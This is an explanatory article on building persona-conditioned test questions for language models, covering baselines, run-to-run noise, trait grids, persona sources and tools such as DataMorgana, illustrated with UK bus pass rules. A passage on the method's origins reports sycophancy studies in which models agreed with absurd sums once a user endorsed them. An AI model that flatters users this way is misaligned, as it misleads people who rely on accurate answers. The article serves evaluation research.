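# Persona-conditioned test questions for language models: who is asking, and whether it changes the question or the answer

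## What a persona does in a test question

Persona-conditioned testing is a method for evaluating large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The evaluator asks a model questions that appear to come from people who differ in age, education, literacy, region or income, and compares how well the model answers each of them. Collecting questions from real people is slow and expensive across many groups and topics, so evaluators often give a second language model a short description of a person, called a *persona*, and ask it to write a question that person might ask a chatbot.

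A persona can be as short as "age 46-65, low digital literacy" or as detailed as a paragraph of biography. The method assumes that the description changes the question or the answer, and that the change is the kind the evaluator intended, but either assumption may not hold.

### Askers, roles and the three models

"Persona" has two meanings in research on language models. A *role persona* is the role the model is given, as in "you are a doctor". An *asker persona* is a description of the person supposedly asking the question, which Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) call an "inquiry persona" in *Who's Asking?*. A survey that *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) draws on divides the literature the same way, into role-playing, where the model acts a part, and personalisation, where it adapts to a user. The hotel experiment in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*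 (2026) used asker personas. The model was always the adviser, and the user was either on a business trip with the company paying for everything or a student travelling the world on a tight budget.

The two uses overlap when a model writes a question as a 70-year-old would. The same description is then a role for the model that writes the question and a description of the asker for the model that answers it.

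Most of these tests involve three jobs, done by up to three models. The *generator* writes or rewrites the test questions. The *tested model*, the one being evaluated, answers them. A *judge model* grades the answers or checks the questions, usually because there are too many for people to read. For instance, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to rate the political stance of texts by other models on a five-point scale.

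A *persona label* is the record of trait values stored with a question in the data file. A *cue* is anything in the input from which the tested model could infer who is asking, such as a stated trait, a name, a dialect, a writing style, or an earlier conversation. A label can affect the tested model only through a cue.

### Three links, and one question about a passport

A persona can reach the answer by two routes. On the longer route the label shapes the question and the wording of the question then shapes the answer. On the shorter one the evaluator shows the persona to the tested model directly. That makes three links to check:

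- (a) from the persona label to the generated question;
- (b) from the question's wording to the answer;
- (c) from the persona label, shown directly to the tested model, to the answer.

The generator takes a *seed question*, such as "How do I renew my passport?", and rewrites it for several personas. One might be a 22-year-old student who does everything on her phone, and another a retired 71-year-old man who rarely goes online.

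For the student, the generator might write, "Hi, what's the quickest way to renew my passport?" For the retired man, it might write, "Good afternoon. Could you please explain how I would go about renewing my passport?" The questions share few words, but both askers want the same thing, and neither mentions any circumstance that bears on it. This is *surface variation*, a difference in wording, length or grammar that leaves what is asked unchanged. If the retired man instead asked, "My passport ran out years ago and I don't use the internet, so is there a paper form?", the difference would be *substantive variation*, because he would be asking for something else and supplying facts that the student does not. When a generator produces only surface variation, equal scores for the two askers are not evidence of how the tested model treats older people who avoid the internet. Counting the persona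 labels does not reveal this problem, because the file still lists two ages and two levels of digital literacy.

Persona-written prompts may vary less than they appear to, even in wording. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) compared two sets of persona-written instructions with two sets written by people. One measure was how much each set shrank under compression, since repetitive text shrinks more. The persona-written sets shrank by factors of 2.84 and 3.20, and the human-written sets by 2.58 and 2.47. The other four measures also showed less variety in the persona-written sets. These measures mostly concern words and grammar, so they don't establish whether the instructions also vary less in substance. The comparison also didn't include instructions from the same generator without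 personas, so personas could have added some variety and still left the results well short of human variety.

Suppose the generator does write the question about the paper form. The tested model may still give both askers the steps for renewing on a website. If the judge model compares both answers with a single reference answer that says to apply on the website, it will mark both as correct and the benchmark will report equal service. In this case, the difference between the askers changed the question but not the answer. The opposite failure is also possible. Given the brisk version and the polite version, which ask for the same thing, the model might quote the current fee to one asker and an out-of-date fee to the other. Style alone does seem able to change answers. Weeber and colleagues report that Truong and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite evaluation prompts in the styles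 of different personas, and that the responses differed significantly from style to style.

On the direct route, the evaluator leaves the seed question alone and adds a line such as "I am 71 and I rarely use a computer." The tested model could ignore the line or mention the paper form, which would be *adaptation*, a change that suits the asker. It could also quote a different fee, which would break *invariance*, the requirement that a trait should leave some part of the answer (here a fact) alone. The evaluator has to decide in advance which parts of an answer may adapt to the asker and which must stay the same. Scoring every change the same way, as bias or as good service, would either penalize the model for mentioning the paper form or reward it for quoting the wrong fee.

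In some designs, the persona labels stay in the data file and the tested model receives only the question, so the persona cannot affect the answer directly. Any gap between age groups in the results must then come from the wording of the questions or from chance. Whether the model receives the labels is the first thing to establish about a public benchmark that has them, such as CitizenQuery-UK.

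Two further properties belong to the dataset as a whole. *Coverage* is how fully the chosen personas represent the traits, and combinations of traits, that matter for the test. If every older asker in the dataset also has low digital literacy, no analysis can separate the effect of age from that of literacy, however many rows there are. *Faithfulness* is whether a generated question keeps the intent and facts it was meant to carry. If a generator turns the renewal question into one about a lost passport, it adds variety, but the tested model will rightly answer it differently, and the evaluator would be wrong to attribute that difference to the asker.

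### Why a baseline, and why more than one run

A test that compares personas also needs a version of the question with no persona. Weeber and colleagues put a yes-or-no health question to the model Gemma-3-27B. With no persona, the model answered yes. When the user's message stated a gender, it answered no, whether the gender was female, male or non-binary. An evaluator who compared only the three genders would have found no difference and missed that stating a gender changed the advice.

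The same holds for questions that a generator rewrites. Any rewriting changes a question, so the evaluator needs a *neutral variant*, which is a rewrite of the seed question by the same generator with no persona. If G is the generator, M the tested model, *s* the seed question and *p* the persona, the evaluator compares M(G(*s*, *p*)) with M(G(*s*, no persona)). Comparing M(G(*s*, *p*)) with M(*s*) would mix the effect of the persona with the effect of machine rephrasing.

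To isolate a persona's effect, everything else has to stay the same, which is difficult. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) describes simulations in which models stand in for users and judge products and documents. In a simulation of screening for clinical trials, the association between professional group and review priority was 0.928 with persona descriptions and 0.063 without them, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). In another simulation, which compared two revisions of an engagement letter, one revision led by 17.25 percentage points with personas and trailed by 15.50 without them. But the experimenters had also assembled the two sets of prompts differently, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the personas alone.

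A language model can also answer the same prompt differently on two runs, and this noise comes mainly from sampling. As *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains, the model gives a score to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder then draws the next token using a pseudo-random number generator. Each drawn token becomes part of the text the model uses to score the next one, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

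Temperature controls how freely the decoder departs from the most likely token. At temperature 0 it always takes the top one, but in practice the output can still vary between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to the way servers process requests from several users in one batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can be enough to swap them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. According to Hydari and Iqbal, fixing the random seed usually does not remove this variation on a commercial service.

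Random variation between runs could distort a persona test. If a model gets each question right 80% of the time, whoever is asking, and each question is run once for the student and once for the retired man, the two results will disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 320 would show one asker getting a right answer and the other a wrong one, without any persona effect. Group averages are safer, since the errors fall on both askers about equally, but any claim about particular questions needs repeated runs. Weeber and colleagues collected three responses to every prompt at temperature 1.0, part of a total of more than 10.5 million. The question generator's output also varies, so two neutral variants of one seed question will differ from each other. A difference between two personas' questions means little unless it is larger than that.

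### Where the method came from

In 2022 Perez and colleagues published behavioural evaluations that they had generated automatically. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred, a tendency called *sycophancy*. The questions opened with a biography. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a question that introduces a politically conservative man of 54 from Dallas, a small business owner and hunter, and then asks how far white people benefit from advantages that Black people lack.

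Wei and colleagues also ran what was effectively a no-persona baseline, asking models whether they agreed with absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 without including a user's opinion. All but the smallest model rejected the sums nearly every time. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to switch to agreeing. The models are long out of date, but the design is still good. Sycophancy results like these are weak evidence about the effects of traits such as age or literacy level, because the users in these tests state the answer they want to hear, and mentioning an age or literacy level doesn't indicate a preferred answer.

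*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built Persona Hub, a collection of 1,015,863,523 personas after near-duplicates were removed. They gave a language model pages of web text and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. A guideline on giving injections to children, for example, produced a paediatric nurse. Because some people leave few traces on the web, the team also asked who had a close relationship with each persona and repeated this for six rounds. The nurse, for instance, led to a chronically ill child. To get questions, they asked a model to guess what a given persona might request. For a moving company driver, it produced a request for instructions on getting a grand piano out of a third-floor apartment.

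Ge and colleagues tested whether different personas produce different output by having a model write mathematics problems for pairs of personas. They measured similarity of meaning using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text. The problems tended to be less alike than the personas. When two personas had a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems scored between 0.6 and 0.75. This is encouraging for link (a), with two reservations. First, the embeddings of two problems can be far apart because one mentions a delivery truck and the other a chemist's flask, even if the arithmetic is the same. Second, the problems became more alike when the prompt required them to concern finance and probability, and a test in which every persona rewrites one seed question constrains the model much more tightly.

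Persona collections released since Persona Hub include FinePersonas, with 21 million personas derived from the web, and Nemotron-Personas-USA, with a million synthetic ones (*Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization*, 2026). Developers use such personas to make training data, and evaluators use them to make tests. *PersonaEval* (2026), for example, presents a system of simulated users for testing surveys, chatbots and websites, though the system has not yet been calibrated against human data.

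Ge and colleagues trained a small model on 1.07 million persona-written problems and held back another 20,000 for testing, of which 11,600 remained after a check on their answers. The model scored 79.4% on this test set, higher than every open model they compared. They advised readers to treat the score as a reference only, because theirs might be the only model in the comparison that had trained on problems of that kind. Tests that draw personas from a public collection have a similar problem, because the tested model may already have trained on questions generated for those personas.

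## Choosing the askers and deciding what should differ for each

Before writing any personas, an evaluator has to decide how each of the asker's traits should affect the answer, if at all. Some traits change the facts of a correct answer. For example, a benefits question can have one answer in Wales and another in England. Other traits, such as a low reading level, change only how best to explain the facts. Many traits should have no effect, such as the asker's gender when the question is about the capital of Australia.

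The asker's gender matters for a question about cancer screening but not for one about Australian geography, so the evaluator has to decide for each topic which traits are relevant.

### One question, sorted

The correct answer to "Can I get a free bus pass yet?" depends on the asker's age and where in the United Kingdom they live. According to the GOV.UK page *Apply for an older person's bus pass*, people in England qualify when they reach State Pension age, and people in Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland qualify at 60. Londoners can travel free from 60, but only within London.

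The explanatory notes to the *Pensions Act 2014* set out a rise in State Pension age from 66 to 67 between April 2026 and March 2028, in monthly steps that depend on date of birth. Someone born on 15 April 1960 reached it on 15 May 2026, and someone born on 10 September 1960 will reach it on 10 March 2027. Both are 66 in December 2026, but if they live in Leeds, only the first can have the pass then, so giving a persona's age as "66" doesn't settle the answer. An age band can be worse. "46 to 65" settles the answer in Leeds, where nobody in the band qualifies, but not in Cardiff, where only some people in it do.

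Digital literacy doesn't affect the qualifying age, but it does affect which next step is useful. The GOV.UK page asks people in England and Wales for a postcode and sends them on to their local council, which is little help to someone who doesn't go online and needs a phone number or an office. Reading level affects only the wording. Gender should affect nothing, although the pension age behind the English rule was once 60 for women and 65 for men. The notes to the *Pensions Act 2014* describe a gradual equalisation that began in 2010 and was due to finish in 2018. Because rules like this change, the evaluator should date the decisions about which traits matter, as well as the answer key.

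| Trait | Whether the asker qualifies | How to apply | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Date of birth | Changes | Same | Same |
| Digital literacy | Same | May change | May change |
| Reading level | Same | Same | May change |
| Gender | Same | Same | Same |

Sorting by part of the answer, as the table does, helps because a trait that is allowed to change one part can still damage another. A model that simplifies its answer for a weak reader in London might omit that the free travel stops at the edge of London. An evaluator who had marked reading level only as "may adapt" would accept the omission.

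### What goes wrong without the sorting

Suppose two people aged 62 ask about the bus pass, one in Cardiff and one in Leeds. One model tells the Cardiff asker to apply now and the Leeds asker to wait until 67. Another tells both to wait until State Pension age. A test that counts any difference between askers as bias will fail the first model and pass the second, although the Cardiff asker would miss five years of free travel by following the second model's advice. A test that rewards tailoring could wrongly give credit to a model that tells a woman she qualifies at 60 and a man that he qualifies at 65.

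The first kind of test is much more common. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups alike. Only three required the model to recognise a difference between groups and also made clear what a right answer was.

Wang and colleagues then wrote eight question sets of their own. Each has 1,000 questions on which the right answer singles out a group and 1,000 on which it doesn't. One question asks which candidates a synagogue may restrict itself to when it hires an executive director. *DiffAware* is the share of the first thousand on which the model picks the correct group. *CtxtAware* is the number of those correct picks divided by the sum of those picks and the questions in the second thousand on which the model wrongly singles out a group. Both scores are necessary because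 a model that always singles out a group, and picks the correct one whenever there is one, gets a perfect DiffAware of 1 but a CtxtAware of only 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,000) = 0.5.

Two models that scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, rarely got above 0.75 on either measure. Telling models to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware and lowered CtxtAware. These are 2024 models answering multiple-choice questions about groups, so the numbers don't apply to questions from members of a group, but the test design does. A persona test should include pairs of askers who need different answers and pairs who need the same answer, and should score the two kinds separately.

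More recent models do better when they decide in two steps. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models first label a case as calling for equal or different treatment, then answer with the label in view. On four of the same question sets, this method gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 pairings of model and question set. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because a model can raise its DiffAware score just by singling out groups more often. Zhang and colleagues also found that giving a model the correct label did not always improve its final answer and sometimes made it worse. Still, the result is a reason to decide beforehand which cases call for different treatment, rather than have a judge model work out whether a difference is fair while it grades the answer.

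An evaluator can settle a bus pass question by looking up the rule. Wang and colleagues call such questions descriptive and distinguish them from normative ones, where the answer depends on values. Suppose someone mentions a low income while asking how to read an electricity meter. Whether the answer should mention hardship grants is a normative question, so the evaluator can't settle it by checking an official page. The evaluator has to choose, and should record the choice so that others can dispute it.

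How the tested model learns about the trait also matters. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (2023), Lucy and colleagues asked people how a system that suggests replies to messages should react to language that hints at someone's identity. Some wanted no adaptation because the hints were unreliable. One pointed out that a person's name can come from an ethnic group whose culture they weren't raised in. Free prescriptions raise the same problem. NHSBSA, which runs the scheme, includes people who are pregnant and hold an exemption certificate among those entitled. A woman's name is poor evidence of pregnancy, so a test of this rule should vary pregnancy rather than gender. If a question leaves out a trait that the answer depends on, the model should ask for it or give the rule for each case. For the bus pass, that means asking where the person lives or listing each nation's rules.

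### Three kinds of literacy

"Low literacy" in a persona label can refer to reading, health or digital literacy. Reading literacy is the ability to understand ordinary written text. Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and act on health information, which includes knowing roughly how the health service works. Digital literacy is the ability to use devices and online services. These abilities tend to go together in a population, but a person can have one without the others. For example, a retired barrister may be unable to attach a file to an email, and a software engineer may not know that antibiotics do nothing for a cold.

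Different askers also change a question in different ways. Someone who reads poorly might use a few short words to ask whether prescriptions are free, or copy out a sentence from a letter and ask what it means. A good answer uses short sentences and common words, and gives the same facts anyone else would get.

Someone with low health literacy might write well and ask, "I've got diabetes, so why did the chemist charge me?" On NHSBSA's list, a specified medical condition only qualifies a patient for free prescriptions if they also have a valid medical exemption certificate. This asker doesn't know that certificates exist. A good answer tells her, so it may well be longer than the answer an expert would need.

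An asker's low digital literacy may not show in the wording of the question. They may want to know where to pick up a form, and a good answer gives them a way to apply without using a website.

An evaluator who asks a generator for "a person with low literacy" doesn't specify any of this. The generator may only add spelling mistakes, which would be a poor test of whether the model detects that a patient has never heard of the certificate.

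### How many askers

Next the evaluator has to decide which combinations of traits to test. Suppose there are four traits with three levels each:

- age: 40, 62 or 70
- region: England outside London, London, or Wales
- digital literacy: low, middle or high
- reading level: low, middle or high

Using every combination gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 profiles. At 200 questions per profile, that is 16,200 questions, and three answers to each makes 48,600 answers to grade.

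A much smaller design starts from one reference person, say a 40-year-old in England with middling literacy of both kinds, and changes one trait at a time. It needs 1 + (4 × 2) = 9 profiles and 1,800 questions.

An *orthogonal array* also needs nine profiles and 1,800 questions but spreads them out. For any two traits, each of the nine possible pairs of levels occurs exactly once:

| Profile | Age | Region | Digital literacy | Reading level |
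|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | England | Low | Low |
| 2 | 40 | London | Middle | High |
| 3 | 40 | Wales | High | Middle |
| 4 | 62 | England | Middle | Middle |
| 5 | 62 | London | High | Low |
| 6 | 62 | Wales | Low | High |
| 7 | 70 | England | High | High |
| 8 | 70 | London | Low | Middle |
| 9 | 70 | Wales | Middle | Low |

Both smaller designs have trouble with combined effects, where two traits together have an effect that neither has alone. Under the bus pass rule, for example, nobody qualifies at 40 and everybody does at 70, so region matters only at ages in between. Suppose a model applies English age limits in Wales, and many of the test questions depend on age limits. It gets 90% of answers right for every profile except 62-year-olds in Wales, for whom it gets 60%.

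The design that changes one trait at a time includes a 62-year-old in England and a 40-year-old in Wales, but no 62-year-old in Wales, so all nine profiles score 90% and the evaluator misses the fault.

The orthogonal array does include such a person, as profile 6, but the result is misleading in another way. Profile 6 also has low digital literacy. The average for low digital literacy, over profiles 1, 6 and 8, is (90 + 60 + 90) / 3 = 80%, while the middle and high levels both average 90%. The evaluator would conclude that the model does ten points worse for people with low digital literacy, although digital literacy did not cause the difference. By the same arithmetic, the model would also appear to do ten points worse for good readers.

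Using all 81 profiles solves the problem. Nine of them are 62-year-olds in Wales, three at each level of digital literacy, so every level averages 86.7% and the low scores are correctly linked to the combination of age and location. A design with 27 profiles and 5,400 questions solves most of it. This design includes every combination of three traits and sets the fourth by a formula from those three, so a combined effect of two traits can't be mistaken for the effect of a third. It can still sometimes be mistaken for another combined effect.

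The sorting can reduce the number of questions further. If the official rules combine only age and region, the evaluator can test every combination of the two with nine profiles of middling literacy, then add four profiles that change one kind of literacy at a time. That makes 13 profiles and 2,600 questions. This design would miss any case where the model combines traits that the rules don't, for instance by talking down to older people who read poorly. The same counting applies to the trait grid of a public benchmark such as CitizenQuery-UK.

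### Where the personas come from

A grid fixes only the traits it includes, so the rest of the person, such as a job, a town or a temperament, has to come from another source.

Letting the generator invent the askers is the easiest approach, but it can leave out whole groups of people. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe a person who would answer each one that way, including age, gender, race and religion. GPT-3.5 made 91% of its people women, and Llama 3.2 3B made all of them men. GPT-4o and both Llama models made about 99% or more of theirs white. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made about a third of its people Asian and none of them Black. No model produced a Muslim or Jewish persona. Average ages fell between 28 and 32, so the personas would be of little use in a test about bus passes.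 Repeated runs gave nearly the same mix each time, so generating more personas would not have added the missing groups.

GPT-4o produced the questionnaires by simulating a group of mostly female students, so there was no correct mix of people to recover. But models given the same input should at least be consistent about whether everyone is a man.

Amidei and colleagues then changed every questionnaire to give the highest possible score on Psychoticism, a scale associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They know of no research that links Psychoticism to being non-binary. An evaluator who used such a generator to create hostile askers, to see whether a model stays helpful when people are rude, could end up comparing non-binary people with everyone else. These are 2024 models,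 and newer ones may behave differently. Either way, it takes little effort to specify every trait that bears on the answer and tally the traits the generator filled in by itself.

Sampling personas from demographic statistics, as the Nemotron personas do with US data, avoids the worst of this. But the sample can match only what the statistics record, and a census doesn't usually record whether people can follow the instructions on a medicine bottle. US statistics are also the wrong basis for choosing who asks about a British bus pass. Banks of personas derived from web pages, such as Persona Hub, offer far more variety in jobs and interests, but their mix isn't matched to any real population. A persona like "a moving company driver" also comes with no age, region or reading level, so the evaluator would have to add them.

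A newer approach tries to make the personas as varied as possible. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persona Generators* that stress tests should not aim to match a population, because the users who cause failures are often rare. Their generator takes a short description of a setting and a few dimensions along which people should vary. It first decides where each persona sits on those dimensions, then writes the full descriptions. To improve the generator, they had a language model repeatedly rewrite its code and kept the versions whose personas gave the most widely spread answers to questionnaires, with another model playing each persona.

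On ten questionnaires that the search had not used, the best generator scored 0.82 for coverage of the possible answers, compared with 0.73 for a random sample of Nemotron personas and 0.65 for a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 had reworked for diversity. Paglieri and colleagues also compared 100 personas from each source with 1,000 real people who had taken a Big Five personality test. The researchers' own personas covered 62.9% of the human range, and 98% of them fell within realistic bounds. The Nemotron personas covered 51.5% of the range.

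That comparison is a little unfair to Nemotron, which matches demographics and not temperament. More important for a test builder, it measures the spread of questionnaire answers, and two personas can disagree on every item of a personality test and still ask for a bus pass in the same way. The generator accepts any dimensions the evaluator names, so it could spread personas over digital and health literacy, but someone would then have to check that their questions differ too.

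"Diverse" also covers two aims that conflict. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) picked small sets of personas from a pool derived from Persona Hub. One method tried to ensure that as many members of the pool as possible were close to a chosen persona. Another tried to make the chosen personas as different from each other as possible. With the first method, 90% of the pool was within a fixed distance of a chosen persona, compared with 59% for a random choice. With the second, only 0.5% was within that distance, although the two most similar personas in the set were twice as far apart as those in the first set. The same conflict appeared when Moon and colleagues used two further methods to write new personas beyond the pool.

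On creative tasks, such as thinking up uses for a tin can, sets of very different personas led to more varied responses in all 12 matched comparisons. Such sets are promising for finding unexpected failures, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. The difference between personas here is the distance between embeddings of their descriptions, and two askers can be far apart on that measure yet need the same answer. If the evaluator already knows which traits matter, a grid of those traits covers them more directly.

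### Matching a population or oversampling rare askers

Persona studies often don't make clear whom their personas stand for. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 43% aimed at an unspecified "general population". Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative, and 60% used artificial interactions, unlike the way people normally use a chatbot. The review covers role personas as well as asker personas. It looked only at each paper's main text, so it may have missed relevant details in appendices.

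The range of traits was also narrow. Gender appeared in 25 papers and age in 19, but economic status, language and disability appeared in only five each. The tally doesn't include literacy of any kind, although one of the sample personas has "average" computer skills. For a test of public services, other traits are more likely to change what a good answer contains than the ones researchers use most.

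Sampling personas in proportion to the population can leave too few questions for small groups. Suppose 2% of the people who use a service are over 75 and never go online. In a proportional set of 1,800 questions they get 36, which is too few to tell a real gap from chance. Giving them 200 of the 1,800 questions solves that problem but distorts the overall score. If the model is right 50% of the time for this group and 90% for everyone else, its average over the population is 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 90 = 89.2%. The plain average over the test is (200 × 50 + 1,600 × 90) / 1,800 = 85.6%. Weighting each group's score by its share of the population restores the 89.2%.

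Paglieri and colleagues similarly say that an evaluator can resample a set of personas covering the full range of people to match any population. This works only if the evaluator knows each group's share of that population. These shares are easy to find for age and region, but much harder to find for, say, people in Wales with low health literacy.

Which figure matters depends on what the evaluator means by fair. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues note in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that fairness can mean equal performance across groups or a minimum standard for every group, depending on the setting. A model that is right 70% of the time for everyone meets the first standard but may fail the second, while one that is right 95% of the time for most people and 85% for the rest fails the first but may meet the second. Both standards require a result for each group, so both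 call for oversampling rare groups. A proportional sample is better for estimating how many wrong answers a service will give in a year, but a group that makes up 2% of users will have little effect on that total, however badly the model performs for it.

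## Writing the questions for each persona

The evaluator can have a generator write a question for each asker about a source text, or rewrite a seed question in the asker's manner. The evaluator can also put a statement about the asker in front of an unchanged question, or collect questions from real people who have described themselves. The choice of method affects how to interpret a gap between two groups' scores.

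### One question, four ways

The seed question "I'm 62 and live in Cardiff. Can I get a free bus pass yet?" fits both Gwen, who rarely goes online, and Carys, who does everything on her phone. The sample questions that follow are illustrations, not real generator output.

To invent questions, the generator uses a source text and the persona to write something that person might want to know. The text could be the official guidance on bus passes and State Pension age. For Gwen, the generator might write, "What age do you get a free bus pass in Wales?" For Carys, it might write, "My sister in Leeds was born on 10 September 1960. When can she get her bus pass?" Only the source text stays the same, so the persona can change the question a lot, and the text supplies an answer to grade against.

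Rewriting keeps the request but changes how the person phrases it. Gwen's version might be, "Good morning. I am 62 and I live in Cardiff. Am I old enough for a free bus pass yet, please?" Carys's might be, "62, live in cardiff, can i get a free bus pass yet". The right answer to both is yes. If the evaluator also lets the generator add circumstances, Gwen's version could end with "I don't use the internet, so how would I apply?" That is probably closer to what she needs to know, but the two questions would then need separate answer keys. Truong and colleagues restyled evaluation prompts this way, and *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) applies a similar idea to search queries.

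One method is to put a first-person statement before the seed question. The tested model would read "I rarely go online" or "I do everything on my phone", followed by the seed question word for word. Akpinar and colleagues did this with factual questions that have the same answer for everyone. Some of their personas suited the question, but others came at random from Persona Hub and might have no obvious reason to ask it. Because the question never changes, this method can't test whether a generator can write like Gwen.

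Real people who fit a persona might ask something very different from the question written for it. One 62-year-old in Cardiff might type "bus pass", and another might explain that she has a bad hip and is spending a lot on taxis. The evaluator can reduce this variation by giving everyone the same task, such as finding out whether they can travel free, but the wording will still vary a lot. According to *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), studies of search users found more than fifty wordings for a single information need. Real people's traits are also correlated, so it is hard to attribute a gap between groups to any one trait.

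The table shows which of the three links each method can test: (a) whether the persona label changes the question, (b) whether the question's wording changes the answer, or (c) whether showing a persona directly to the tested model changes its answer.

| Method | What stays the same | What varies | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing from a source text | The text | Topic, difficulty, facts, wording | (a), and (b) only among questions matched on topic and difficulty |
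| Rewriting a seed question | The request, if the rewrite is faithful | Wording, and circumstances if allowed | (a) and (b) |
| Adding a statement | The whole question | The statement | (c) |
| Collecting from real people | Nothing, or the task | Everything else | (b) if they share a task, and (c) if the model also sees their traits |

An evaluator can also combine methods. Gwen's rewrite and the neutral variant, each with and without her statement in front, make four prompts. Comparing the answers separates the effect of her wording from the effect of saying who she is.

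### When the persona also picks the topic

Suppose a model's answers don't depend on who is asking. It gets 95% of questions about the qualifying age right, but only 60% of questions about when a particular person reaches State Pension age. If 80% of the questions invented for Gwen are of the easier kind, the model scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88% on her questions. If 30% of Carys's questions are of that kind, it scores 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5% on hers. The benchmark would then show the model doing 17.5 percentage points worse for people who use their phones for everything.

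This mix of questions can also hide a real fault. If the model did 17.5 points worse for Gwen on both kinds of question, its overall scores for the two women would be equal.

Comparing the women separately on each kind of question solves the problem in this example, but only because there are just two kinds and someone has sorted them. Real questions also differ in difficulty within a topic, so it is safer to have every persona ask about the same fact. If people like Gwen really ask the easier questions, the unadjusted score of 88% is a fair estimate of how often the model will be right for them, but the evaluator would need evidence about real askers to know whether they do.

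### DataMorgana

*Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates questions from documents to test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems. These systems search a collection of documents and give the model what they find.

The evaluator first writes a configuration file that describes categories of users and questions in ordinary language and sets how often each should occur. For a health service, the users might be patients, doctors, clinical researchers and public health authorities. The question categories include whether the question reads like speech or a web search, and whether it opens with something about the asker.

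For each question, the program draws one category from every group and picks a document at random. It puts the document and the category descriptions into a prompt, and the generator writes three candidate questions with answers. A filter removes candidates that make no sense without the document, don't fit the categories, or have answers the document doesn't support. The program keeps one of the rest.

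The user categories added very little variety. Filice and colleagues generated 2,019 questions from 147 articles on coronaviruses, then repeated the process without some of the categories. With all of the categories, 37% of the questions shared four consecutive words with another question. This share rose to 40% without the user categories and to 91% without the question categories. Average similarity in meaning was almost the same with the user categories (0.249) as without them (0.247).

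This is partly because there were only four kinds of user, compared with 32 combinations of question categories. Technical vocabulary also raises scores on these measures, so questions from simulated experts scored as more varied than those from non-experts. Still, an evaluator can't assume that naming four kinds of user will produce four kinds of question. One of DataMorgana's sample questions is "I live in a tropical area. When do most flu cases happen?" The asker's circumstances matter there, and they come from a question category that calls for an opening statement about the asker. An evaluator who wants such details should request them directly.

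Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *LiveRAG*, used DataMorgana to make a benchmark of 895 questions for a competition between retrieval systems. The simulated users were experts, novices, researchers and journalists. The persona descriptions said that experts ask complex questions and novices ask very simple ones, yet the experts' questions proved slightly easier for the competing systems. Carmel and colleagues suggest that experts' specific terms make the right document easier to find. A lower score for novices on such a benchmark therefore wouldn't establish that a system treats novices worse, because their questions may be harder. Drawing documents at random evens out the topics only on average, and the persona still influences what the generator asks about each document.

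Invented questions can also be invalid. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) generated questions from documents without using personas, required a supporting quotation for every answer and used a program to check the quotations against the source. Human annotators still judged about 15% of the questions unclear, unanswerable or otherwise invalid. If a persona such as a confused novice makes invalid questions more common, that group's score will fall even if the model answers its valid questions equally well. The evaluator should therefore check validity separately for each persona.

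### How instructions to the generator go wrong

If the prompt for every persona ends with "use simple, clear language", the generator is likely to write plainly for all of them, so a barrister and someone who struggles to read letters ask the same tidy question. The evaluator may only want readable questions, but the line is a direct instruction about wording, while the effect of a trait like "low reading level" on wording has to be inferred. Lines like this are worth looking for in the generation prompt of a public benchmark such as CitizenQuery-UK.

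An instruction that applies to every persona can also exclude whole types of question. DataMorgana's prompt has a rule against referring to the source document, because a real asker wouldn't have it. That is reasonable for most askers, but it discourages questions like those of someone who copies a sentence from a letter and asks what it means.

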